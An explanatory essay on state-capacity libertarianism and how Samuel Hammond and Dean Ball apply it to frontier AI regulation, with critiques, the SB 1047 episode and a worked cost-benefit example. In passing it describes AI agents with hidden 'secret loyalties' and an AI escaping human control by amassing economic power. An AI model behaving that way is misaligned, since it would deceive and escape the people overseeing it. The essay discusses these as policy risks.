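# State-capacity libertarians and market liberals who support targeted AI safety measures

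## What is state-capacity libertarianism, and who applies it to AI?

State-capacity libertarianism is the view that markets work best under a strong, competent and limited state. The economist Tyler Cowen, director of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, gave it that name in January 2020. In political economy, state capacity means a government's ability to adopt a policy and carry it out competently, which is distinct from its size. Few people call themselves state-capacity libertarians, but a larger group holds some version of the view. Most of them are market liberals, who favour markets and oppose regulation by default but accept that the state has a role.

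Some of these writers have turned to advanced AI, which they think could cause a catastrophe. They still oppose most of the rules that others have proposed to prevent one, especially rules that would make companies ask permission before releasing a model. They favour disclosure by the leading developers, independent audits and a government with enough expertise to use both. The main figures are Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball, who both worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank in Washington.

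### Cowen's post of January 2020

Cowen set out the view in *What libertarianism has become and will become*, a New Year post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He thought the libertarian movement had hollowed out. One branch had drifted towards Ron Paul and the alt-right, while the more respectable branch survived but won few new adherents. He also thought old-style libertarianism had little to offer on problems like climate change. He wrote that the "smart" classical liberals and libertarians had already moved on.

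The post lists eleven propositions with little argument. The most important one distinguishes a state's strength from its size. Cowen says a strong state need not be very large or tyrannical, and that it should treat maintaining and extending capitalism as one of its main duties. His example is Denmark. He would like its government to be smaller, but he counts the country among the freer and more secure places in the world. He also warned that rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, as they were in Germany and Japan. *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism*, in which the economists Murphy and O'Reilly (2020) later tested Cowen's claim, gives a clearer example of strength without size. Sweden and Singapore both do well what they set out to do, although Sweden sets out to do much more.

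Cowen also argued that many American failures come from excess regulation, but many others come from a lack of state capacity. In his view, American governments cannot address climate change, do much for schools, fix traffic or spend their discretionary money well. He wants far more immigration, but still thinks the government needs clear standards for who may not enter and a court system able to apply them. He thinks such problems call for state capacity, "albeit to boost markets", which sets him apart from people who simply want a more active government. He wants the state to support science, nuclear power and infrastructure because growth depends on them, and he thinks growth can help people more than transfer payments do. He also said the post was not a call for heavy regulation of the big technology companies.

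Cowen had already urged libertarians in *The Paradox of Libertarianism* (Cato Unbound, 2007) to look for places where stronger institutions would also strengthen liberty, and listed pandemics and natural disasters among the threats to liberty that the old categories missed. He also told them there to embrace "growing government", a phrase that critics held against him in 2020, when he was insisting that a government's strength and its size are different things.

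### Hammond's explanation

Later that month Hammond, then director of poverty and welfare policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, tried to explain why people were moving towards this view. His essay, *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"* (2020), appeared almost three years before the release of ChatGPT and starts with technology. He wrote that social media and artificial intelligence could make governments and corporations much more powerful and efficient, while information technology exposes official corruption and makes it easier to raise a crowd. A weak illiberal state under that pressure may fall into anarchy or rebuild itself as a high-tech surveillance state on the Chinese model. Hammond wanted governments that could keep order and stay answerable to their citizens (he borrowed the phrase "narrow corridor" for this balance), with privacy protections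 built into the technology.

Another of Hammond's motives was closer to irritation at outdated public services. People can hail a car or pay the rent from a phone, but getting a passport or a property title may still require handwritten forms, waiting in line and a Social Security number, a system that dates from 1936. An older generation of libertarians partly welcomed this inconvenience. Hammond recalled that David Boaz of the libertarian Cato Institute, asked which one law he would abolish, chose tax withholding, because he thought the government could never collect half of what it does if people had to write a cheque. Hammond thought the strategy of keeping government inconvenient fails even on its own terms, because bad government makes voters distrustful, and distrustful voters turn to strongmen sooner than to small-government reformers. He preferred the example of Estonia, whose electronic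 administration makes taxes automatic and compliance easier, and has let the country cut its public workforce dramatically.

The remaining motive was the diffusion of authority. In San Francisco, the council and homeowners could block the new housing a mayor wanted. Hammond argued that the city government was too weak, though many libertarians would say there was too much of it. He argued similarly about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that oversees it. He accepted that shrinking the agency is sometimes right, but compared doing so as a general rule to amputating a broken arm. Competitive salaries, career civil servants and strong internal watchdogs make an agency harder to capture, and clear lines of authority help voters see whom to blame.

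Hammond illustrates state capacity with Alberta's campaign against rats. In 1951 the province's agriculture minister released a report arguing that Alberta should ban them. The province set up a control zone along its border with Saskatchewan, sent armed investigators to patrol it, blew tracking powder beneath buildings and handed out free poison. By Hammond's account, Alberta has stayed free of rats since. The programme costs $377,000 a year and saves millions. He says what matters for the definition is that the government adopted a policy and saw it faithfully enacted, and the other details are incidental. Whether the policy is good is a separate question. Hammond adds that state capacity would be an evil if officials applied similar methods to human beings, and that Albertans need not worry about this only because a humane culture, constitutional law and the agriculture ministry's narrow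 remit restrain their government.

Although Hammond had made the case, he declined the label because he found it "oxymoronic". In his view, American libertarianism descends from Jefferson and Thoreau and treats liberty as something people win against the state. Following the economist Arnold Kling, he wrote that libertarians see politics as a conflict between liberty and coercion, while conservatives see it as one between civilisation and barbarism. He considered the wish to rescue institutions from collapse or managed decline conservative, so he called what Cowen had named state-capacity libertarianism "a species of conservatism".

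### The libertarian critique

Other libertarians answered Cowen within days, and many first discussed what the term meant, because he had not defined it. The law professor Ilya Somin, in *Tyler Cowen on "State Capacity Libertarianism" II*, complained that Cowen did not say how to measure capacity or how to tell the tasks a state should learn to do better from those it should drop. Hardly any libertarian disagrees with the phrase if it means only that a state should perform its basic functions well, but almost all do if it means a state strong enough to control most of society.

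Because Cowen had left "state capacity" vague, David Henderson, an economist at the Hoover Institution, treated it as a matter of money. In *The Meaning of Libertarianism* (2020), he argued that a lack of capacity could not explain mediocre American public schools, because spending per pupil had risen from $9,073 to $12,760 in 29 years, after inflation. When Henderson posted a summary on the site Econlib, a reader replied with a definition from Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama, the scholars Cowen had cited. They define capacity as how effectively a state provides its services, however many or few it provides. "That could well be," Henderson answered, adding that Cowen had not made it clear. By that definition, higher spending without better results is evidence of low capacity, so Henderson's figures support Cowen's argument.

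Henderson's main objection applies whichever definition is used. It comes from public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians, officials and voters as people who pursue their own interests. Unlike a shopper buying steak with his own money, politicians and officials spend other people's money, and have little reason to count the cost of a regulation or to withhold favours from their friends. A voter who works hard to improve the government bears the whole effort but gets a tiny share of the benefit, so few voters bother. The Mises Institute's *Thoughts on Tyler Cowen's "State Capacity Libertarianism"* argues more bluntly that skilful technocratic management has no constituency, and that a public-choice economist ought to know that.

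Hammond's remarks on civil servants and watchdogs are a partial reply, because some government designs create better incentives than others. He added that cutting government also requires state capacity. Canada reduced federal spending by about 20 percent between 1992 and 1997, and Hammond, quoting Cowen, suggested that Canadians accepted the cuts because they trusted the people who proposed them. But the politicians who would have to enact a better design face the incentives Henderson describes, so although Hammond shows that reform can happen, he doesn't show that it usually will.

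Another objection is that a capable government may use its capacity badly. Henderson argued that officials can draw on the latent power of such a state more easily than on that of a weak one, whatever its architects intended. Somin noted that state institutions can regulate, imprison and kill people, and that voters lose track of a state that does more. *The Inadequacy of State Capacity Libertarianism*, a legal writer's critique of Cowen at Law & Liberty, accepted strong government on condition that it stays "focused, restrained, and, where possible, competitive", with constitutional checks to frustrate special interests. Nobody on Cowen's side denies the danger, and Hammond concedes it outright in his passage on Alberta. Avoiding it depends on the restraints, which Cowen's post hardly discusses. The objection is stronger once the capable state has advanced AI.

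The economists Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter, writing for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market institute in Massachusetts, argued that Cowen had cause and effect backwards when he credited state capacity with making countries rich. In their account, a society that grows rich attracts aggressors, and it either builds a strong state to resist them or is conquered by a stronger neighbour. The rich countries that remain therefore all have strong states, whether or not that strength made them rich. Geloso and Salter still endorsed the call for government to be effective as well as smaller.

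Murphy and O'Reilly put numbers on the question. They estimated an equation that, leaving out the control variables, has the form

$$g = \alpha F + \beta C + \gamma (F \times C)$$

where $g$ is a country's annual growth over the following five or ten years, $F$ is its score for economic freedom and $C$ its score for state capacity. If free markets and capable states reinforce each other, as Cowen holds, $\gamma$ should be positive. With a standard index of government effectiveness as the measure of capacity, $\gamma$ came out negative in all four versions of the test. At an average level of capacity the estimated effect of economic freedom on growth was 0.52, compared with 0.76 in a version without the combined term. The two economists concluded that, to a first approximation, freedom and capacity are substitutes. They found no strong support for Cowen and also did not find that capacity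 is irrelevant to growth. The capacity scores come largely from expert and survey ratings, and an analysis of national growth rates cannot settle whether a particular agency is able to do a particular job, which is closer to what the AI writers want to know.

*Private Governance, Not State Capacity*, an article by an AIER economist in The Daily Economy, makes a different complaint, that Cowen overlooked alternatives to the state. It accuses him of a "nation-state fallacy", the assumption that nobody will deal with a social problem if government doesn't, and argues that voluntary institutions can also write rules and enforce contracts. The economist admits to struggling for examples when friends ask, and would probably vote for a state-capacity libertarian anyway. Ball's later proposal for private auditors of AI companies draws on the same tradition of private governance, although his auditors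 need the government's approval.

The coronavirus arrived a few weeks after this exchange and gave both sides new evidence. Brink Lindsey, a Niskanen Center writer who had discovered libertarian ideas in the 1970s, argued in *What the Pandemic Revealed* (2020) that the gravest failures were failures to act. He granted that the Food and Drug Administration had disastrously restricted testing. But he thought no private firm would ever have organised the testing, contact tracing and isolation that slow an epidemic, and that libertarianism's only advice on how to make government better at such work is "less". Lindsey proposed effective government, rather than small government, as the goal. His own evidence could support either side, since the agencies that botched the first tests had thousands of employees and billions in funding. He also kept the libertarian view of the police, prisons, immigration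 authorities and armed forces, where he thought abuse of power was the real problem.

Somin's final answer was a "qualified no". He agreed that a government incapable of doing anything right could not perform even the functions libertarians want from it. But he thought Western governments already had that much capacity, and that libertarians, being few, should focus on getting the state to do less. A government that runs a drug war, he argued, needs no new capacity to run one 10 or 20 percent smaller. That is a fair point about drugs and zoning, where the harm comes from something the government already does, but it applies less easily to a threat from a new technology in private hands.

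### The abundance movement

In 2025 the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson published *Abundance*, a book addressed mainly to American liberals. They argue that the country has too little housing, clean energy, infrastructure and scientific progress, and that well-intentioned rules are a large part of the reason. A review in Commonweal quotes their definition of state capacity as "the ability of the state to achieve its goals", along with their charge that liberals say they believe in government but pass policies that hamstring it. In *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), an interview on Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, Klein described a public toilet in a San Francisco park that was estimated to cost $1.7 million, even though the park already had a water connection. The money went on a process involving seven to nine agencies, rounds of public comment and procurement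 rules that, in Klein's view, nobody had asked for.

Many of the ideas are older than the book, and the Niskanen Center developed a good number of them. Lindsey (2025), introducing a podcast on the movement's history, quotes a description of the centre as "the closest thing to an institutional home for the abundance agenda". The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, works on the same issues, from science funding to infrastructure. The political scientist Steven Teles expects the abundance movement to split into several projects attached to different ideologies, and would consider that a success.

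Klein told Cowen that state-capacity libertarianism is one form of abundance politics, and Cowen called the book one of the best and most important of the year. Both men judge government by what it delivers, and both blame accumulated procedure for much of what it fails to deliver. They disagree about what the state is for. When Cowen asked whether a true abundance agenda would abolish Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes for the old and the poor, and spend the money on science and birth subsidies, Klein rejected the idea because he cares about equity as well as supply. Klein worries that the agenda "does not know what to do about the question of voice", because procedures that let people block a project also protect them from an imperious government. Libertarians have also raised the public-choice objection against the book. The Daily Economy's *'Abundance' of Contradiction*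 accuses Klein and Thompson of admitting that government is a tangle of competing interests and still asking for more of it.

### From state capacity to AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and the companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers. Training compute is roughly the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. It is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage from people misusing an AI system or losing control of it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which could make progress much faster than with human researchers alone. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a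 loose term for AI that matches people across the full range of mental work.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, opens *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone before 2030. Hammond gives his own reasons for concern in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026). He writes that frontier models already work in large teams for weeks at a time and find software flaws that went undetected for decades, and that the prospect of them automating their own research has become "an urgent question of national readiness". He also warns that agencies running untested AI agents on government systems may be letting in software with secret loyalties to someone else.

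Cowen draws a different lesson from the same starting point. In *Does America Need a Deeper State to Save It?* (2026), a debate with the political theorist Francis Fukuyama on The UnPopulist's podcast, he said that any discussion of state capacity that doesn't centre on AI is out of date. He sees AI as the best hope for the growth that would make some $38 trillion of federal debt bearable, and he wants to know how fast the government can put it to use. He praised federal policy towards the industry as excellent, which had so far mostly meant leaving it alone and sometimes overriding state laws. Fukuyama objected that a flourishing private industry is no evidence of state capacity, which he defines as a bureaucracy's ability to turn a legislature's mandates into results. Cowen replied that the government "knows when to leave them alone". But if restraint counts as capacity, the concept no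 longer distinguishes a government that chooses not to act from one that can't. Hammond's definition keeps that distinction, so it is more useful for AI policy.

In March 2025, Klein and Cowen argued over how Washington should prepare for AGI. Cowen wanted early layoffs and imagined a foreign-aid agency of 350 people plus AGI. Klein wanted to decide first what the government would have the AI do. He said that if AI produces many more promising drugs, testing will become the bottleneck, and the agencies responsible may need more staff and easier access to trial subjects. Both were thinking of the government as a user of AI. Hammond and Ball also ask whether the government can understand and check the companies that build AI.

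Hammond moved from social policy to technology. According to his Foundation for American Innovation profile, he was a graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, an economist for the Canadian government and director of social policy at Niskanen. He then joined the Lincoln Network, later renamed the Foundation for American Innovation. According to the Lincoln Network's announcement, his remit included both state capacity and the effect of AI on American institutions. He became its chief economist and director of AI policy. Hammond shares the support for science subsidies that Cowen attributes to state-capacity libertarians. In written testimony to a House committee (2025), he called robust federal science funding "indispensable".

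Ball also spent years working on how government works before he wrote about AI. His *Biography* lists work on state and local policy at the Manhattan Institute, followed by jobs at the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation, a Hoover Institution programme on state and local governance, and the Mercatus Center, where he began writing about AI. In 2025 he worked in the White House science office, where he was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. By early 2026 he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a policy fellow at Fathom, and he wrote the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He later joined OpenAI.

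| Person | Institution | Tradition | Main position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Hammond | Foundation for American Innovation; earlier Niskanen Center | State capacity, which he regards as a kind of conservatism | Prepare government for AI that automates its own research; keep untested AI agents off its systems |
| Dean Ball | Foundation for American Innovation and Fathom until 2026, then OpenAI | Classical liberal and conservative | Private auditors of AI developers, approved by government |
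| Tyler Cowen | Mercatus Center | Libertarian | Leave development alone, override state laws, bring AI into government |
| Ezra Klein | *The New York Times* | Abundance liberal | Decide what government wants from AI, then clear the bottlenecks that AI will create |
| Daniel Castro | Center for Data Innovation | Pro-innovation technology policy | Make AI safer without slowing its progress |

These people hold related views but don't form an organised school. One libertarian blog, 200 Proof Liberals (2020), treated Cowen's clumsy name as an invitation to found a school and give it a better name, but nobody has really done either. Cowen, who coined the term, is the least inclined of the group to ask anything of AI developers. People who share his view of the state but worry more than he does about AI make the case for safety measures.

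## Why accept serious AI risk and still oppose most AI regulation?

Put together from the writings of Hammond and Ball, the argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI is dangerous enough that a free society may act to prevent its worst uses.
2. Nobody yet knows enough about the technology to write comprehensive rules for it.
3. Early rules tend to persist, and bad ones could entrench a bad order or concentrate power.
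4. Government should therefore adopt a few targeted rules for the leading developers and remove many existing rules elsewhere.

### The danger

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) lists four features that set frontier AI apart from the major technologies of the past half-century. Developers intend it to match or exceed human intellectual ability, so it could do any mental work people do at a computer, including fraud, intimidation and cyberattacks. It is software, so anyone who finds a harmful use can repeat it at very little cost and overwhelm society's defences. It also gets cheaper fast. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 percent a year, on top of falling hardware costs, so a capability that is expensive today should cost about a tenth as much within twelve months. Finally, researchers don't fully understand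 how the models work or how to control them. Ball doubts they will ever solve this perfectly and expects them to muddle through piece by piece.

Because costs fall so quickly, a capability that only a few companies have this year may be widely available next year. Ball therefore looks to frontier models to see what criminals will soon be able to do. He thinks free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new capabilities. He also rejects the common market-liberal answer that government should simply punish harmful uses. If AI agents can commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police have to investigate each one at taxpayers' expense, and the developer has little reason to prevent more.

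In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. He meant AI that is robustly better than humans in every cognitive domain. He thought it unlikely that such a system would turn on humanity by itself. The most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses, he said, so an AI that wanted power would do better by creating economic value than by starting a war. It would also need control of physical equipment, he added, which people replace over decades. But an AI that came to own much of the economy would have escaped human control in an important sense, and Ball admitted he didn't know whether to call that loss of control.

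Ball was much more worried about misuse. When people argued that the law already makes a terrorist liable for causing a pandemic, he replied sarcastically, "I look forward to suing them." He also worried that AI might leave most people with little economic power even as output soared.

Hammond's *Ninety-five Theses on AI* (2024), published on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, covers more topics with less argument. It consists of short claims in ten groups, the first of which holds that oversight of the leading laboratories is prudent. Hammond says a person can doubt that most AI regulation is useful, and even that AGI is near, and still want the government to monitor what frontier models can do. He defends this monitoring for its option value, since it would let the government act later if events require it.

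Hammond has other reasons to worry about AI. He expected progress to speed up, but thought AI would surpass human reasoning only with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A few months later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. He doubted that AI would leap suddenly to godlike intelligence, because computing power is limited, but he thought recursive self-improvement could still produce dangerously powerful systems on existing hardware. He regards superintelligence as destabilising even if engineers solve the alignment problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He doesn't think superintelligence is inevitable, because the two or three American companies driving the race have some freedom to choose what they build.

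Hammond also argues in the theses that dismissing such dangers as science fiction is a failure of imagination. He writes that a forecast of 2050 that doesn't resemble science fiction is implausible, and that plenty of things that sound like science fiction are physically possible. This rebuts a bad reason for disbelief, but doesn't show that any particular danger is likely. The remaining groups of theses cover open-source AI, the dispute over acceleration, the political upheavals that follow new technologies, and biology, where Hammond thinks a "post-human transition" has more ways to go badly than well.

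### What nobody knows yet

The case for restraint owes a lot to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that no planner can collect all the information an economy runs on, because it is scattered among millions of people. This is known as the knowledge problem. Ball applied the same idea to AI in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He described a society as an information-processing system in which everyone is working out how to handle each new level of AI capability. He thinks policy becomes brittle if a small circle of officials makes those decisions instead.

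In his 2025 paper, Ball borrows another distinction from Hayek, between a nomocratic order, which rests on agreed processes, and a teleocratic order, which pursues a particular goal. Ball wants a nomocratic structure for AI, with procedures and checks for solving problems as they appear, and he compares designing it to designing the US Constitution. A legislature taking this approach would decide who may set safety standards and how to settle disputes about them, but would not write the standards itself.

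Hayek's argument gives a stronger reason to leave the users of AI alone than to leave its developers alone. Knowledge of how AI might help a hospital or a building inspector is scattered, and a central rule will miss most of it. Knowledge of what the most capable models can do is concentrated in a handful of companies, which a government can question. Ball makes a similar point when he says that the law can deal with frontier development without a large increase in state capacity, because so few firms do it. Nobody in or out of government knows what AI will look like in five years, though.

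Hammond thinks it unwise to write comprehensive legislation at a technological turning point because the "basic ontology" of what the law would regulate is in flux, meaning that lawmakers don't yet know what kinds of things there will be to regulate. He still held this view in November 2026, when he argued that superintelligence needs new laws and concepts, and that treating it like the old debates about social media algorithms would be a category mistake. For example, he says lawmakers can't yet define humanoid robots without accidentally regulating the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner.

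Ball gave Wiblin a more technical example. AI models at the time of the interview could not reliably pick up new skills from experience the way a person does. Developers might get around this by greatly enlarging the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Or they might find a way for the model to keep adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. Ball thought a bigger window would not change AI governance much. A model that adjusts its own weights might soon differ from the one its developer tested, and would pose a whole different set of risks. Ball didn't want to write rules that assumed either outcome.

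The history of California's SB 1047 gives some support to this caution. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models, which it identified by their training compute. OpenAI released its o1 model before the veto, and Ball says in *How I Approach AI Policy* (Hyperdimensional, September 2025) that the bill's thresholds were out of date by then.

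The same episode also shows the risk of waiting for evidence before legislating. Ball had opposed SB 1047 partly because models could not yet reflect on their work, catch their mistakes and backtrack, and he had publicly promised to change his position if they learned to. By his own account, o1 appeared within about a month of the bill's last amendments, and after using it for a few weeks he decided it met his condition. He went on to support a milder successor, SB 53, but that law came a year after the evidence he had asked for. He correctly points out that no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented, but nobody knew that in advance.

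Ball's record as a forecaster also counts against the claim that nobody knows enough. In the June 2026 interview he said that little about AI's technical development had surprised him, and that he had expected models with frightening cyber capabilities about when they came. If he could foresee them, a well-advised legislature might have prepared for them. The best answer is that predicting a danger is easier than knowing which rule would reduce it. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a RAND study, lends this some support. It describes the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against catastrophic harm as uncertain, and uses a panel of 24 experts to identify the most promising ones.

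Ball relied on this answer in February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He noted that American law then had no safety or security standards for frontier models, no cybersecurity rules for the companies that build them, no requirement to test AI systems engineered by other AI systems, and no specific limits on what a company could do with the results of recursive self-improvement. He still opposed imposing such rules for the time being, because he doubted that policymakers could design any of them well and thought that an attempt would probably make safety practices worse. He preferred to continue trusting the companies, provided that independent experts could check whether they kept their word.

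### Why early rules may last

"Regulation invites path dependency," Ball told 80,000 Hours, meaning that an early choice limits later ones even after people learn it was wrong. His example was open-source AI, which he had entered the field partly to defend. If a few AI companies become overwhelmingly rich, models that anyone can run might spread some of that power around, but a safety law that made open models impractical would have removed that remedy. He also said that open source might turn out to be terrible. He feared that government would commit itself before anyone knew, and cause the outcome it was trying to avoid.

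Ball also worries that interest groups could capture a central regulator. AI companies might do so, especially if the regulator has to rely on their technical expertise, but he thinks other groups are a bigger danger. AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies, which are among the most powerful lobbies in American politics. If one agency can hold up AI products, these groups will press it to protect their work, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's output. An agency set up to deal with pandemics and cyberattacks could end up protecting jobs. Ball accepts that society might want to protect some of those jobs, but he wants legislatures to decide that openly.

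As evidence, Ball cites laws in Nevada and Illinois that bar chatbots from providing mental health services. These laws show that professions will use regulation against AI, but also that interest groups don't need a central AI regulator to do so, since the legislatures acted without one. A regulator might make lobbying easier, or it might draw some of it away from the states. His other example, Colorado, is also ambiguous. The state passed a broad AI law modelled partly on the European Union's AI Act, then kept trying to delay it because nobody could say what compliance required. That is a good argument against vague laws but weaker evidence for lock-in, since legislators who keep postponing a law are not stuck with it in the way Ball fears.

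The concern about concentrated power is strongest for the most ambitious proposals. Ball said that anyone who took rogue AI as the main threat would have to treat computing power like uranium, with governments tracking it worldwide and licensing anyone who bought large amounts. He thought this would require far more surveillance of private life than people are used to, and Wiblin agreed that it would make the concentration of power much worse.

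### Targeted regulation and broad deregulation

Hammond argues that the best response to AI probably combines targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors. By targeted regulation he means rules for the few laboratories that might build AGI, such as safety tests and disclosures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Many market liberals would prefer to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hammond thinks this approach sounds friendlier to markets but often leads to much broader regulation, as it did in the EU's AI Act, because far more organizations use AI than develop frontier models. In his paper, Ball similarly objects to laws that make companies throughout the economy file risk assessments before they use AI.

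The separate argument for deregulation is that legislators wrote existing laws expecting officials to enforce them imperfectly. If AI makes monitoring easy, those laws will become much stricter even if their text stays the same. A speed limit, for example, restricts drivers far more when a camera catches every speeder than when police enforce it a few times a day. Hammond also thinks that old regulations hold back the commercial use of AI more than new AI laws do. Ball cites safety rules that require a person to inspect a building site when a drone could do the job.

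Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is much more worried about catastrophe, went through the theses and agreed with 71, disagreed with 23 and could not decide about one. Excluding those he thought too obvious to count, he put his agreement at about 60 percent. He found the case for overseeing the frontier laboratories overwhelming. He also endorsed combining targeted regulation with broad deregulation, which he said would be the right policy even without AI.

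They differed more over timing. Mowshowitz accepted that it is usually unwise to legislate in detail while the basic categories are changing, but thought government moves too slowly for lawmakers to wait long. Hammond wanted the states to avoid a patchwork of AI safety laws. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, but saw a case for California to act because Congress would not. He also agreed that many regulations will become obsolete, but added that many decisions to leave something alone will too. Hammond's argument from rapid change doesn't address that point, because when facts change quickly, a decision not to regulate also rests on assumptions that may soon be wrong.

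### Can government afford to react?

Waiting for evidence is a poor policy if the first clear evidence is a disaster, and Wiblin pressed Ball on this point. A government that waits until the danger arrives may not have time to build the institutions it needs, he said, but if it adopts rules a little early, it can see how they work and revise them. He did not expect AI to settle down soon, so there would never be a perfect time to legislate. He also gave reasons to delay, including that legislatures tend to pass rules and then neglect them.

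Ball answered that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. Having worked in the White House, he could guarantee that American government behaves this way, and he thought there were reasons not to want it otherwise. He allowed exceptions, such as encryption. Experts know with something close to mathematical certainty that quantum computers could break existing encryption, and they know the remedy, so he thought the government was right to set standards for new encryption in advance. He thought parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity were similar.

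This is a reasonable general view of democracy, since officials who act on their own forecasts may impose burdens that nobody asked for. But it doesn't meet Wiblin's objection, because a government that waits to react to an engineered pandemic will act only after people have begun to die. Ball's exceptions are a better reply, because they leave room for early action against a danger that experts understand well. In the highlights that Wiblin published with the interview, Ball also conceded that government is best suited to handling catastrophic risks, which markets, insurance and lawsuits may not handle efficiently. So the two men disagree more about which AI dangers people understand well enough to justify early action than about whether government should ever act early.

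Wiblin also asked whether Ball was withholding his best judgement. Doctors sometimes recommend one thing to a patient but would choose another for themselves, and the patient may prefer to hear what they would choose. Ball replied that he would hold back even if he were emperor of the world, because he distrusts his own intuitions. He is willing to bet on his forecasts in financial markets, but being 60 or 70 percent confident is not enough for him when a policy affects many people. But how confident someone needs to be depends on what happens if they are wrong. People buy fire insurance even though they are almost certain that their house won't burn down. Ball's standard makes sense if a mistaken rule would do about as much damage as a mistaken delay, but much less sense if the delay could be fatal.

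In his exchange with Ball, Wiblin supposed that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control was about 10 percent. He argued that this level of risk left government with options between doing nothing and policing the world's computers. It could support research into how models work, the development of AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and transparency requirements for companies. Ball agreed that all of these would be useful in many possible futures, including ones in which AI never goes rogue, because terrorists might still misuse it. In his September 2025 post, he defended such "no regrets" measures against critics who wanted him to face harder trade-offs. He thought those trade-offs should wait until breakthroughs made them necessary.

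### Cowen, Alexander and the meaning of uncertainty

Ball thinks uncertainty justifies small steps, whereas Cowen had earlier used it to argue against worrying much at all. Cowen (2023) wrote in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, first posted on Marginal Revolution that March, that nobody at the beginning of the printing press had any real idea what it would bring, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. His response to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He argued that destruction is easy to describe and a functioning future society is hard to describe, so people who argue about the subject for long talk themselves into pessimism, and at some point one's "inner Hayekian" has to step in.

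Cowen then anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American safety and slow technological change is ending anyway. If people face upheaval in any case, he argued, they should at least get the benefits of AI, and America should get them before China does. "We should take the plunge," he concluded. He still favoured work on alignment and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. A summary of his EconTalk conversation, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), includes the libertarian complaint that people who fear extinction are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

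Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The situation is radically uncertain, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless.

Alexander then tries to find a better version of Cowen's argument, and considers two. One is that inventions have a good record, since people have made many and none has killed everyone. But someone could equally count the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which usually died out. The answer depends on the comparison chosen, so that choice needs its own justification. The other version gives extinction a 1 percent chance because it is one possibility among a hundred. That assumes all hundred are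 equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more possibilities. Alexander's own estimate was a 33 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and he challenged Cowen to say what probability he meant by "distant possibility".

Alexander has the better argument here, because ignorance about the future doesn't make a bad outcome improbable. His rule of assigning a 50 percent probability under total uncertainty is weaker, since the answer depends on how the question is worded. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* makes a simpler point against Cowen. Engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without being able to predict how nuclear power will affect civilisation.

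Cowen's argument that the old stability is ending anyway holds despite these objections, because it doesn't depend on the risk being small. But Cowen compares going ahead with AI to standing still. Hammond and Ball would also go ahead, but they would make the leading developers disclose what they find, and nothing in his essay shows that this would be worse than going ahead without disclosure.

### A worked example

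A small calculation helps to show what divides these people. Suppose a legislature can adopt a rule now or wait for better evidence. It should act early when

$$p \times e \times H > q \times C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the harm comes before any later rule could take effect, $e$ is the share of the harm that the early rule would prevent, and $H$ is the size of the harm. $q$ is the chance that the early rule is a bad one, and $C$ is the cost of being stuck with it.

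The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the harm is 1,000 units. A comprehensive rule would prevent a fifth of it ($e = 0.2$), but has an even chance of being bad ($q = 0.5$), in which case it would cause a loss of 40 units, so its expected loss is 20. A disclosure rule would prevent only a twentieth of the harm ($e = 0.05$), but has a 30 percent chance of being bad, in which case it would cause a loss of 5 units, so its expected loss is 1.5.

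| Chance that harm comes first ($p$) | Expected benefit of comprehensive rule (cost 20) | Expected benefit of disclosure rule (cost 1.5) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 1 | Wait on both |
| 0.05 | 10 | 2.5 | Adopt disclosure only |
| 0.20 | 40 | 10 | Adopt both |

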